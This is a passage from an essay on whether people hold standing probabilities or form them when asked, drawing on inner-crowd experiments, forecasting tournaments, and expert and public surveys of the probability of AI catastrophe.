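Reconsidering can also help by giving a person a second answer to average with the first. In a 2008 study, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Some people gave it straight away and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with Belgian students in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). The table gives the mean squared error in each study, where lower is better.

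| Study and timing of the second guess | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, straight away | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, straight away | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The second guesses were worse than the first in every row, yet the average of the two was better than either. This suggests that people use only part of what they know for their first guess, and that a second guess brings in some of the rest. It isn't clear that waiting helps. Averaging improved on the first guess by 95 points for Vul and Pashler's participants who waited and 47 for those who didn't, but among the Belgian students the gains were 50 with a wait and 48 without.

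The figures also give a rough idea of how much of the error is persistent. If a person's two errors are *a* and *b*, the squared error of the average is (a² + b² + 2ab)/4. For Vul and Pashler's three-week group, that means

(542 + 610 + 2 × ab) / 4 = 447,

so *ab* averages 318. This is the error that the two guesses have in common, and it comes to about 55% of the squared error of a single guess. For the Belgian students who waited three weeks, the share is about 69%. The true shares may be higher, because the instruction to give a *different* guess pushed the two answers apart.

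In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tested whether people gain more from a second estimate if they reason their way to it from different assumptions. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, ten from each century from the 16th to the 19th. Then 50 of the students had to assume that their first date was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and give a new date. The other 51 simply dated the events again.

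A second estimate is most useful if it errs in the opposite direction from the first. Suppose an event happened in 1700 and a student first says 1710. If she then says 1680, the average is 1695, which is five years out, even though her second answer was twice as far off as her first.

Averaging the two dates reduced the error by 4.1% for students who had reasoned about their mistakes and by 0.3% for those who had just answered again. Averaging with another student's first answer would have reduced it by 7.1%. Of the 50 students who had reasoned about their mistakes, 12 ended up less accurate. The students knew little about the subject. Their first dates were typically off by about 131 years, while answering "1700" every time would have given a median error of about 100 years.

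White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage for the reasoning. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated each student's gain from averaging on each event and taken the median. But the students who just answered again repeated their first date 20.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the reasoning group. A repeated date has a gain of exactly zero, so 29 of those 51 students had a median gain of zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

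In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that people really are reluctant to change their answers, and that a measure of accuracy needn't ignore this. They conceded that the advantage depends on the measure used. White and Antonakis's measure is at least as reasonable as theirs, so the experiment is decent evidence for asking twice but weak evidence for reasoning between the two answers.

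Later work has had similar problems. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* describes five experiments in which 6,425 adults made their second estimate from the perspective of someone they often disagree with. The average of the two estimates became more accurate, but critics who reanalysed the data found no gain. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports three further experiments with 2,884 people, which suggest that the method works only for hard questions. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* also concludes that the benefit of averaging depends on how people make their second guess.

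Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hard question, but it differs from most of the questions in these experiments, which are about quantities such as dates and percentages where people can easily be wrong in either direction. If the evidence supports a 3% probability of catastrophe and an expert first says 8%, her second answer can't be more than three points too low.

### Beliefs that the question creates

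A person can give the same probability twice without having believed it before she was first asked. Feldman and Lynch (1988) explain how in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*. When a respondent has no belief on a subject in memory, being asked about it can lead her to form one. She may then remember her answer and use it to answer later questions. According to Feldman and Lynch, she will do so if the answer comes to mind and seems to her a better guide to the new question than anything else she thinks of.

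Suppose the image-recognition researcher has typed 5% for human extinction, and then reads a question on the next page about whether governments should slow down AI development. The day before, she would have thought about her research funding and said no. Now she remembers the 5%, finds it alarming, and says yes. If many respondents do the same, an analyst will find that people with a higher p(doom) are more likely to support slowing AI down. He may conclude that fear of extinction had already shaped their views on policy, when many of them connected the two only while filling in the form.

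Questions can affect what people do as well as what they say. *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* reports three large field studies of consumers, some of whom had answered a survey about what they intended to buy. The researchers estimated what both groups had intended before the survey. The correlation between those intentions and actual purchases was 58% greater among the surveyed consumers. In a 1993 study of more than 40,000 Americans, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein found that asking people whether they planned to buy a car raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35%.

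If a pollster returns after some weeks and finds that an expert uses her 6% estimate in her inferences and plans, he learns that she believes it now. He doesn't learn whether she believed it before his first visit, because his question may have led her to form the belief.

The same applies if she says 6% in June and again in July. She may have already believed it in May, or worked it out in June and remembered it, or worked it out both times from the same few considerations. Herzog and Hertwig's students couldn't see their first answers, yet they repeated a fifth of their dates exactly, even though they were typically off by more than a century. They can hardly have had settled beliefs about most of those dates.

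A better test would be to ask a random half of the experts for their p(doom) in June, then ask all of them for it in July, along with their views on AI policy. If the experts already had settled views, the June question should make little difference. If p(doom) and policy views are more closely related among those who answered in June, the first survey probably helped create the connection.

### Old answers against new ones

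In most of these experiments, as in those on decomposition, participants formed both of the compared answers during the experiment. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers probably had no opinion about the Sabines beforehand. Halberstadt and Levine's basketball fans may well have had favourites already, and listing reasons may have led them to abandon a good standing opinion. Or they may have given a poor answer to a question they had never considered. Comparing the two groups' accuracy can't distinguish these explanations.

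Football provides a closer comparison. Singleton, Reade and Brown, in *Going with your Gut*, studied 150 people who predicted the scores of all 380 English Premier League matches in the 2017–18 season and could revise each prediction until the match began. Measured against the actual results, revised predictions tended to be worse than the same person's earlier ones, even after allowing for each person's forecasting ability, and people generally changed the number of goals by too much. But participants chose when to revise, so they may have reconsidered mainly the matches they found confusing. Their original predictions were also recent and made for the same forecasting game.

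A direct test would need to compare people who had recorded a probability for an event long before with equally knowledgeable people who had never considered it. Both groups would have to answer on the same day, with the same time to think.

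## Forecasting tournaments and the value of prior thought

Forecasting tournaments come fairly close to this test. Their organisers post questions such as whether North Korea will launch a medium-range missile in the next three months, which most participants have probably never considered. Participants form a probability on request, revise it whenever they like, and get a score once the outcome is clear. Some return to a question several times, while others first answer it weeks after it opens. Researchers can therefore compare a probability that one person has been revising for a month with one that someone else formed that day.

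IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. A team called the Good Judgment Project won it. At the end of each season, the project gave the most accurate 2% of its volunteers the title of *superforecaster*.

The project used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps for all possible answers. On a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance:

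- If it happens, she scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.
- If it doesn't, she scores (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125.

If she believes 75% and says so, she should expect an average score of 0.375. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she should expect 0.42, which is worse, so she does best by being honest.

### What accurate forecasters did

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who forecast up to 199 events over two years. Their average score was 0.30, while giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. They made only about 1.6 forecasts per question, so most of their forecasts were first attempts. Probabilities formed on request can therefore be informative, at least for events a few months away.

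Volunteers who revised their forecasts more often made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.49). So did those who spent longer looking at a question before answering (−0.30), those who worked in teams (−0.30) and those who had training in probability (−0.17). Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of −0.22 with error.

The link between thinking time and accuracy remained when Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts. But volunteers chose how long to think and were paid the same however accurate they were, so those who took longer may simply have cared more. The project assigned people to teams at random, and team members thought for longer and made better forecasts. However, they also shared news and criticised each other's reasoning, so the extra time may not explain their better forecasts.

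The evidence on training is stronger because people were randomly assigned to receive it. The training took about an hour and taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, combine several sources and revise their forecasts as news came in. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that it improved accuracy by 8–10% in each of the four seasons. Learning how to form probabilities therefore helped people with questions they had not yet been asked.

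The reasons people wrote down also predicted their accuracy. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, examined what forecasters wrote when they first answered a question. One forecaster, estimating the chance of a North Korean missile launch, wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The second forecaster used a *comparison class*, a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens.

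Karvetski and colleagues used software to look for comparison classes in 69,263 forecasters' explanations from the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters who used comparison classes more tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.32), as did those who weighed competing views (0.28). In a later tournament with 485 forecasters from an online work platform, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20. The results for competing views fit Koriat and colleagues' finding that listing reasons on both sides improved calibration.

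Longer explanations were a weaker sign of accuracy. Forecasters who were told that their explanations would be judged against the project's guidelines wrote about 21 more words each time but were only slightly more accurate.

A pollster might learn little by asking experts whether they used a comparison class. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had used one, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's assessment. The pollster would do better to ask experts for their reasons and read them. He would still have to judge whether a comparison class was suitable, which is difficult for AI catastrophe because people disagree about which past events are similar.

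### First forecasts and later ones

Atanasov and colleagues also studied how 515 forecasters revised their answers to 481 questions. The table shows how much a forecaster's error changed, in standard deviations, when a habit was one standard deviation stronger. Negative numbers mean less error.

| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revising more often | +0.01 | −0.18 |
| Making larger revisions | +0.12 | +0.04 |
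| Re-entering the same probability | +0.03 | +0.05 |

Frequent revisers' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their final forecasts were much better. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they probably had less to correct. Making small revisions did not itself make them accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with smaller revisions, the final forecasts got worse by up to 4%.

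Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly more error. This is weak evidence against relying on an estimate that someone has long repeated unchanged, although the forecasters who re-entered their numbers had at least returned to the question.

Some revisions were probably occasion noise. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and updates her forecast until she knows the answer. If she responds perfectly to the evidence, the squares of her changes should add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average. Atanasov and colleagues found that most forecasters' totals were higher than perfect updating would produce. The excess averaged 0.074 for those who made large revisions but only 0.006 for those who made small ones.

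A last forecast can be better than a first one because the forecaster has thought more, or because there is less left to predict. In late April, almost anyone can see that a secure president will probably still be in office on 1 May. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann point out that standard accuracy scores don't fully account for questions getting easier as the deadline nears.

Atanasov and colleagues estimated separately how error changed with the number of forecasts someone had made on a question and with the time since it opened. Each further forecast reduced error by 0.012 standard deviations, while the time from a question's opening to its close reduced it by 0.726. Someone's fifth forecast was therefore only about 0.05 standard deviations better than a first forecast made at the same point. On a typical question lasting 81 days, four earlier forecasts improved accuracy about as much as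 waiting five more days.

This is the closest the tournament comes to comparing old opinions with new ones, and having an earlier opinion hardly helped. But forecasters chose when to answer, so someone who first answered on day 60 may have been following the subject for weeks, or may have picked the question because she knew a lot about it. The number of forecasts someone made is also a poor measure of how much she thought between them.

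AI forecasting systems provide further evidence that a forecaster doesn't need a standing credence to forecast well. Such a system usually has no probability for the next Nepali election until someone asks for one. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in 2026 that the best human forecasters' lead over the best AI systems was shrinking, and predicted that the systems would catch up in about six months.

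### Whether tournaments have tested decomposition

Forecasters are often told to break a question into parts, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments didn't test this advice separately. In its first year, the project tried a course called scenario training, which taught people to use decision trees, imagine more possible futures and avoid overconfidence. A decision tree splits a question into branches, so the course was partly training in decomposition. It did less well than the probability training, and the project dropped it. Since the course taught several things at once, the decision trees may not have caused the weaker results.

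McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, applied a similar idea to AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers might change people's views on the risk. They aimed to find informative questions, not to test whether people who work through a tree of such questions arrive at a more accurate p(doom).

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

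From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts. The 172 questions ranged from what AI would achieve within two years to whether humans would be extinct by 2100.

Participants forecast and debated in four stages, working in teams and exchanging written arguments. Nobody can reward an accurate forecast of extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute instead offered bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other people's forecasts (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

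The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

### Considered views or entrenched ones

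In a discussion of how much question wording had affected a separate survey of the public, a member of the institute's staff wrote that most of the experts already had considered views. If so, they may have heard the main arguments before and had little reason to change their credences. Those credences would then be resilient, like that of Tom, the engineer who had seen 98 tests of a monitoring program.

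This explanation doesn't work as well for the superforecasters, who were generalists. Many of them had probably never put a number on extinction from AI before the tournament, yet the experts couldn't shift them either. If so, within a few months a credence formed on request became about as hard to change as one an expert had held for years.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were entrenched in their views and looked for evidence that confirmed them, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody was likely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also expected other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were.

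Forecasts that are extreme only in the long run are weak evidence of entrenchment, because anyone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive in a few decades would make them too. The misjudgment of other people's views is harder to excuse after months of discussion. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Evidence about AI has little bearing on nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general. If they are wrong about that, their errors will persist, and more debate about AI may do little to correct them.

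Some arguments may also have failed to reach anyone. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast. He said feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and other people's notes were often hasty. Another participant wanted calls instead of comment threads. The newcomers at the Harvard event, by contrast, heard one speaker make his case in person, and most of them raised their probabilities.

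The people who remained were also an unusual group. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction from AI is common. The experts may therefore have agreed partly because they drew on shared sources.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

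The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

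The groups did differ on the AI questions. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, while experts had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%, so the gold medal favours the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. However, climate experts also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Experts may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI.

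Superforecasters who gave extinction a low probability because they expected slow AI progress should have raised their estimates by now, but those who thought people could control even very capable AI have less reason to. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. So much evidence has arrived since then that the age of the 0.38% estimate is a reason for caution in quoting it today.

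Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, so an official couldn't settle the disagreement by trusting whoever did best on those questions. One likely reason is that the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about 45 short-term indicators, so the results gave little evidence about which side was right. Track records may still help with weighting forecasts of AI progress.

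Waiting for the extinction question to resolve would hardly help. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will have a Brier score of 0.0018, and a forecast of 0.38% will have a score of about 0.00003. A forecaster would improve her score by about nine times that difference if she gave the winner of a single election a 61% chance instead of 60%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to these questions, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Forecasters do show some skill over longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of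 nuclear weapons, though not on every subject. But those forecasters could study earlier cases of countries acquiring such weapons.

The signs of a good forecaster may be less useful for unprecedented events. Of the Good Judgment Project questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify, 73% had a deadline that mattered and ended with no change. On those questions, people who made small revisions to their forecasts were clearly more accurate. On the rest, their advantage was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

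## Surveys that ask people for a probability of AI catastrophe

Participants in the persuasion tournament had four months to think about extinction, but most people who give a p(doom) do so in a survey, in a minute or two. Grace and colleagues estimated that their 2023 questionnaire for AI researchers took about 16 minutes. In that time, a respondent might have to give a probability of human extinction and predict when AI would be able to fold laundry.

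### How much the researchers had thought beforehand

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much thought they had already given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, lists the five possible answers in its *FAQ*, from "very little", for people who can't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the subject. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

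Respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. The overall median can still be 5% because a median depends only on the answers in the middle. Suppose nine researchers who have thought little answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 30%, and nine who have thought a lot answer 1, 2, 5, 5, 9, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The group medians are 5% and 9%, and the median of all 18 answers is 5% because four people answered 5% and two of those answers fall in the middle.

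One table in the paper's appendix makes the link with prior thought look much stronger, but one of its figures can't be right. The table shows that 34% of people who had thought little, and 71% of those who had thought a lot, put more than 10% on an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI, such as extinction. If the 71% were correct, that group's median would be above 10%, but another table in the same appendix puts it at 5%.

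The 71% doesn't fit the overall results either. Of the 2,704 people who answered this question, 38%, or about 1,030, put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome. If the table were right, about 1,000 of them would come from the 621 people who had thought little and the 1,113 who had thought a lot, leaving almost none from the 970 or so who had thought a moderate amount. Two entries in the table are probably swapped, and the correct figure would be the 41% listed for extremely good outcomes. The share in the moderate group would then be about 37%, between the other two.

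With that correction, people who had thought more were only slightly more likely to put a substantial probability on disaster. They also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15%, against 10%), so they may simply expect advanced AI to matter more, for better or worse. Respondents who had worked in their field for 20 years or more were slightly less worried. Of these, 48.0% put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. An official who wants to give more weight to experienced people would therefore have to decide whether to count experience of AI research or of thinking about its dangers.

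A common criticism of the survey is that worried researchers were more likely to take part and pushed the result up. AI Impacts replies that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little about AI risk. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey because of that risk, so this is a good reply. But it also means that the survey's best-known number is the typical answer of people like the image-recognition researcher.

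Her 5% could be a rough but sensible estimate, or a way of saying that the chance is small but not negligible. People who had thought more about the subject gave similar answers, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a few years of interest wouldn't have changed her figure much. But both groups could be making the same error, so the similarity doesn't show that either figure is accurate.

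### Signs that respondents made up their answers on the spot

Grace and colleagues tested three wordings of the extinction question on different, randomly chosen respondents. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% when it asked about people's inability to control advanced AI causing the same thing. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Asking about loss of control may have brought a vivid possibility to mind, like the lists of causes of death in the experiments on unpacking.

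But the medians exaggerate this effect. The share of people who answered at least 10% was 47% for the general wording and 51% for the wording about control. That small difference moved the median from 5% to 10% because so many people choose round numbers. The medians may also exaggerate the difference between people who had thought little (5%) and people who had thought a lot (9%).

Questions about timing produced bigger inconsistencies. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain dates, and asked others how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Respondents also expected every *occupation* to be automated about 70 years later than every *task*, although occupations are made up of tasks. People with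 settled views on the future of AI would presumably have been more consistent.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This steady median doesn't show that individual researchers have stable credences. Most respondents in 2023 had not taken part before, and 5% could be the number that people tend to choose when they have no figure in mind. AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026.

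### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, found a far larger effect from how a question is asked. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become US president. It then asked them to fill in "1 in X" for each risk. In the follow-up, the median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

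The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time. Percentages may make people think of whole numbers from 1 to 99, while "1 in X" may remind them of lotteries. The examples could also have lowered the answers by themselves, since some of them were extremely unlikely events. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, answering in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. Testing examples of common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five, would also help.

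The member of the institute's staff who credited the tournament's experts with considered views suggested, in a personal capacity, that the change would therefore have affected them less. It might also have affected superforecasters less, because they are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, and a smaller effect could still be large. If the effect on experts were a thousandth as large, it would still lower their answers by a factor of 600, taking their median from 3% to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

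AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers' answers are badly inflated in this way, because someone who really means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good argument about people who already have a tiny probability in mind, but it is weaker for people who only feel that extinction is unlikely and choose whatever number seems to express that on the scale in front of them.

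AI Impacts also argues that people who think about AI risk for longer will come across other rare events, so if such examples lowered people's estimates, those people should give lower figures. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher ones. But people may think about AI risk for longer because they consider it likely, which could hide a fall in their estimates.

Nobody knows whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth, but the graduates' answers suggest that few of them had a figure in mind before the institute asked. A researcher who has believed for years that the chance is 20% would write "1 in 5" when asked for odds, whatever examples she had just read. Asking the same people in both formats, some weeks apart, would therefore be a simple test for standing credences, although someone who always says "ten percent" would also pass.

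### How easily people change their answers

If considered credences are more resilient, people who know the subject should change their answers less when they hear an argument. The answers Kestin and Soares collected at Harvard fit this prediction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35. The table shows how answers changed among people who took the survey both before and after the event, excluding one who had heard nothing about the subject.

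| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their probability | No change | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The pattern is clear, but it has several possible explanations. Participants chose from seven bands, such as 40–60%, so the eight experts who "did not change" could have moved by several percentage points without leaving their band. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone the talk had just persuaded might have concluded that she had known less about the subject than she thought, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade.

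There was also no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else, so it is hard to know how many people would have changed their answers anyway. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* gives some idea. It reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans, who gave a p(doom), read one argument, and gave a p(doom) again. In the main poll, with about 500 people, 20% raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% left it the same.

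One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised people's probabilities less than most of the other arguments did, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their probability from 26% to 0%. Much of the change in people's probabilities was evidently occasion noise.

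How people entered their answers also mattered. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often than those who typed a number or pressed a button, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who chose from buttons gave substantially lower probabilities to begin with. Two of the buttons were for "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made a low answer seem more acceptable.

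Occasion noise should push answers in both directions, but all nine of the Harvard newcomers who changed their answers raised them. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going up would have been 1 in 512. Something about the event must have moved them, but it could have been the arguments, the speaker's confidence or a wish to agree with him.

The arguments people hear can also determine whether their probabilities rise or fall. In AI Impacts' first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability while 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, answers rose overall. So even if the newcomers at Harvard were responding to the arguments they heard, their new figures partly depended on who chose those arguments.

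### Comparing groups that answered different questions

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey from the summer of 2024 that asked AI researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) came up more often. The low figure for existential risk may not mean that researchers hardly worry about extinction.

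But someone's greatest worry doesn't reliably indicate which outcomes she thinks are likely. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and worry more about misinformation, because she is sure it is already happening or thinks she can do something about it. Another may put the chance of extinction at 1% and still worry about it intensely. The question also lets respondents name only one worry. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to rate eleven scenarios separately. For each one, more than 30% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, including a scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe.

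O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask for probabilities, because they think such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide the researchers' uncertainty. Grace replies that rough guesses are better than none. Open questions have an advantage for studying standing credences, because they show what researchers think of when nobody has mentioned extinction. If Norby is right that people build credences from the possibilities they happen to recall, many researchers who give extinction a 5% chance in a survey may rarely consider it at other times. However, the two surveys had different respondents, and only about 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited gave usable answers.

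People who think about such risks for a living are at the other extreme. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders in AI safety and related fields who were due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover other causes. Respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

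The most recent figures from a broader group of experts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026. The survey asked for the probability, by 2100, of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. Two experts who agree on both figures could still give very different overall probabilities if they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

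| People asked | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who had thought little about the subject | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers who had thought a lot | The same | 9% |
| US public (AI Impacts' polls) | Extinction or substantial disempowerment, if people develop very advanced AI | 11% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
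| College graduates, in percentages | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, in odds with examples | The same | 1 in 30 million |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |

Ranking these groups by expertise to look for a trend would be a mistake, because they answered different questions and prior thought can't be the main reason their answers differ. The Harvard audience gave about twice the probability that the safety leaders did, although more than half of the audience had at most moderate familiarity with the subject. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

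### Learning, self-selection and social influence

Comparisons within a single survey are more useful, because everyone answers similar questions. The AI researchers who had thought more gave a somewhat higher probability of extinction, and there are at least three possible reasons.

People who study AI risk may have learned that the case for taking it seriously is better than it first appears. If so, the 9% deserves more weight than the 5%, and the image-recognition researcher would probably raise her figure if she did the same reading.

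Researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk may instead have been more worried from the start and thought about it for that reason. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers begin with a probability of 20% and the other 800 with 5%. Of the more worried researchers, 60% go on to think a lot about AI risk, compared with 20% of the rest, and nobody changes their mind. The people who have thought a lot are then 120 who say 20% and 160 who say 5%. Their average is 11.4%, compared with 6.7% for everyone else, so prior thought can go with higher estimates without having caused them.

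Self-selection could also explain why familiarity made no difference to the Harvard audience's starting figures. People who know a lot about AI risk may attend such a talk out of professional interest, whatever their p(doom), while people who know little may attend mainly if they are already worried. The newcomers in the audience would then be more worried than newcomers in general, which could hide a link between familiarity and worry in the wider population.

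People who think a lot about AI risk tend to meet each other, and may adopt each other's figures without having a better argument for them. A critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had given them influential memos to read before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The dispute was mainly about which risks deserve more money and staff, but probabilities could spread through a group in the same way.

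Social influence doesn't always raise people's estimates. Of the arguments AI Impacts tested on the public, the least effective at raising p(doom) was that experts take the risk seriously and put, for example, a 5% chance on extinction. A commenter suggested that many participants had started well above 5% and moved towards the experts' number. They may have been right to do so, since expert opinion can be good evidence. But a pollster who later averaged their answers with the experts' would count the experts' opinions twice.

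All three explanations could be partly true. Researchers who had thought a lot also gave higher probabilities to extremely good outcomes, so an explanation that covers only fear is incomplete. People may study advanced AI because they expect it to be important, or studying it may lead them to expect this.

### How to tell them apart

Asking more people how much they have thought about AI risk wouldn't settle the matter, however large the survey. Researchers would need to change how much people think about it, and choose at random whom to change. They could recruit several hundred AI researchers who have given the subject little thought, ask for their p(doom), and randomly divide them into four groups:

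- **Arguments only.** They spend several hours reading the best cases for and against AI risk, without seeing anyone's probability.
- **Figures only.** They see the probabilities that other researchers gave, without any arguments.
- **Both.** They read the arguments and see the figures.
- **Neither.** They spend the same time reading about something unrelated.

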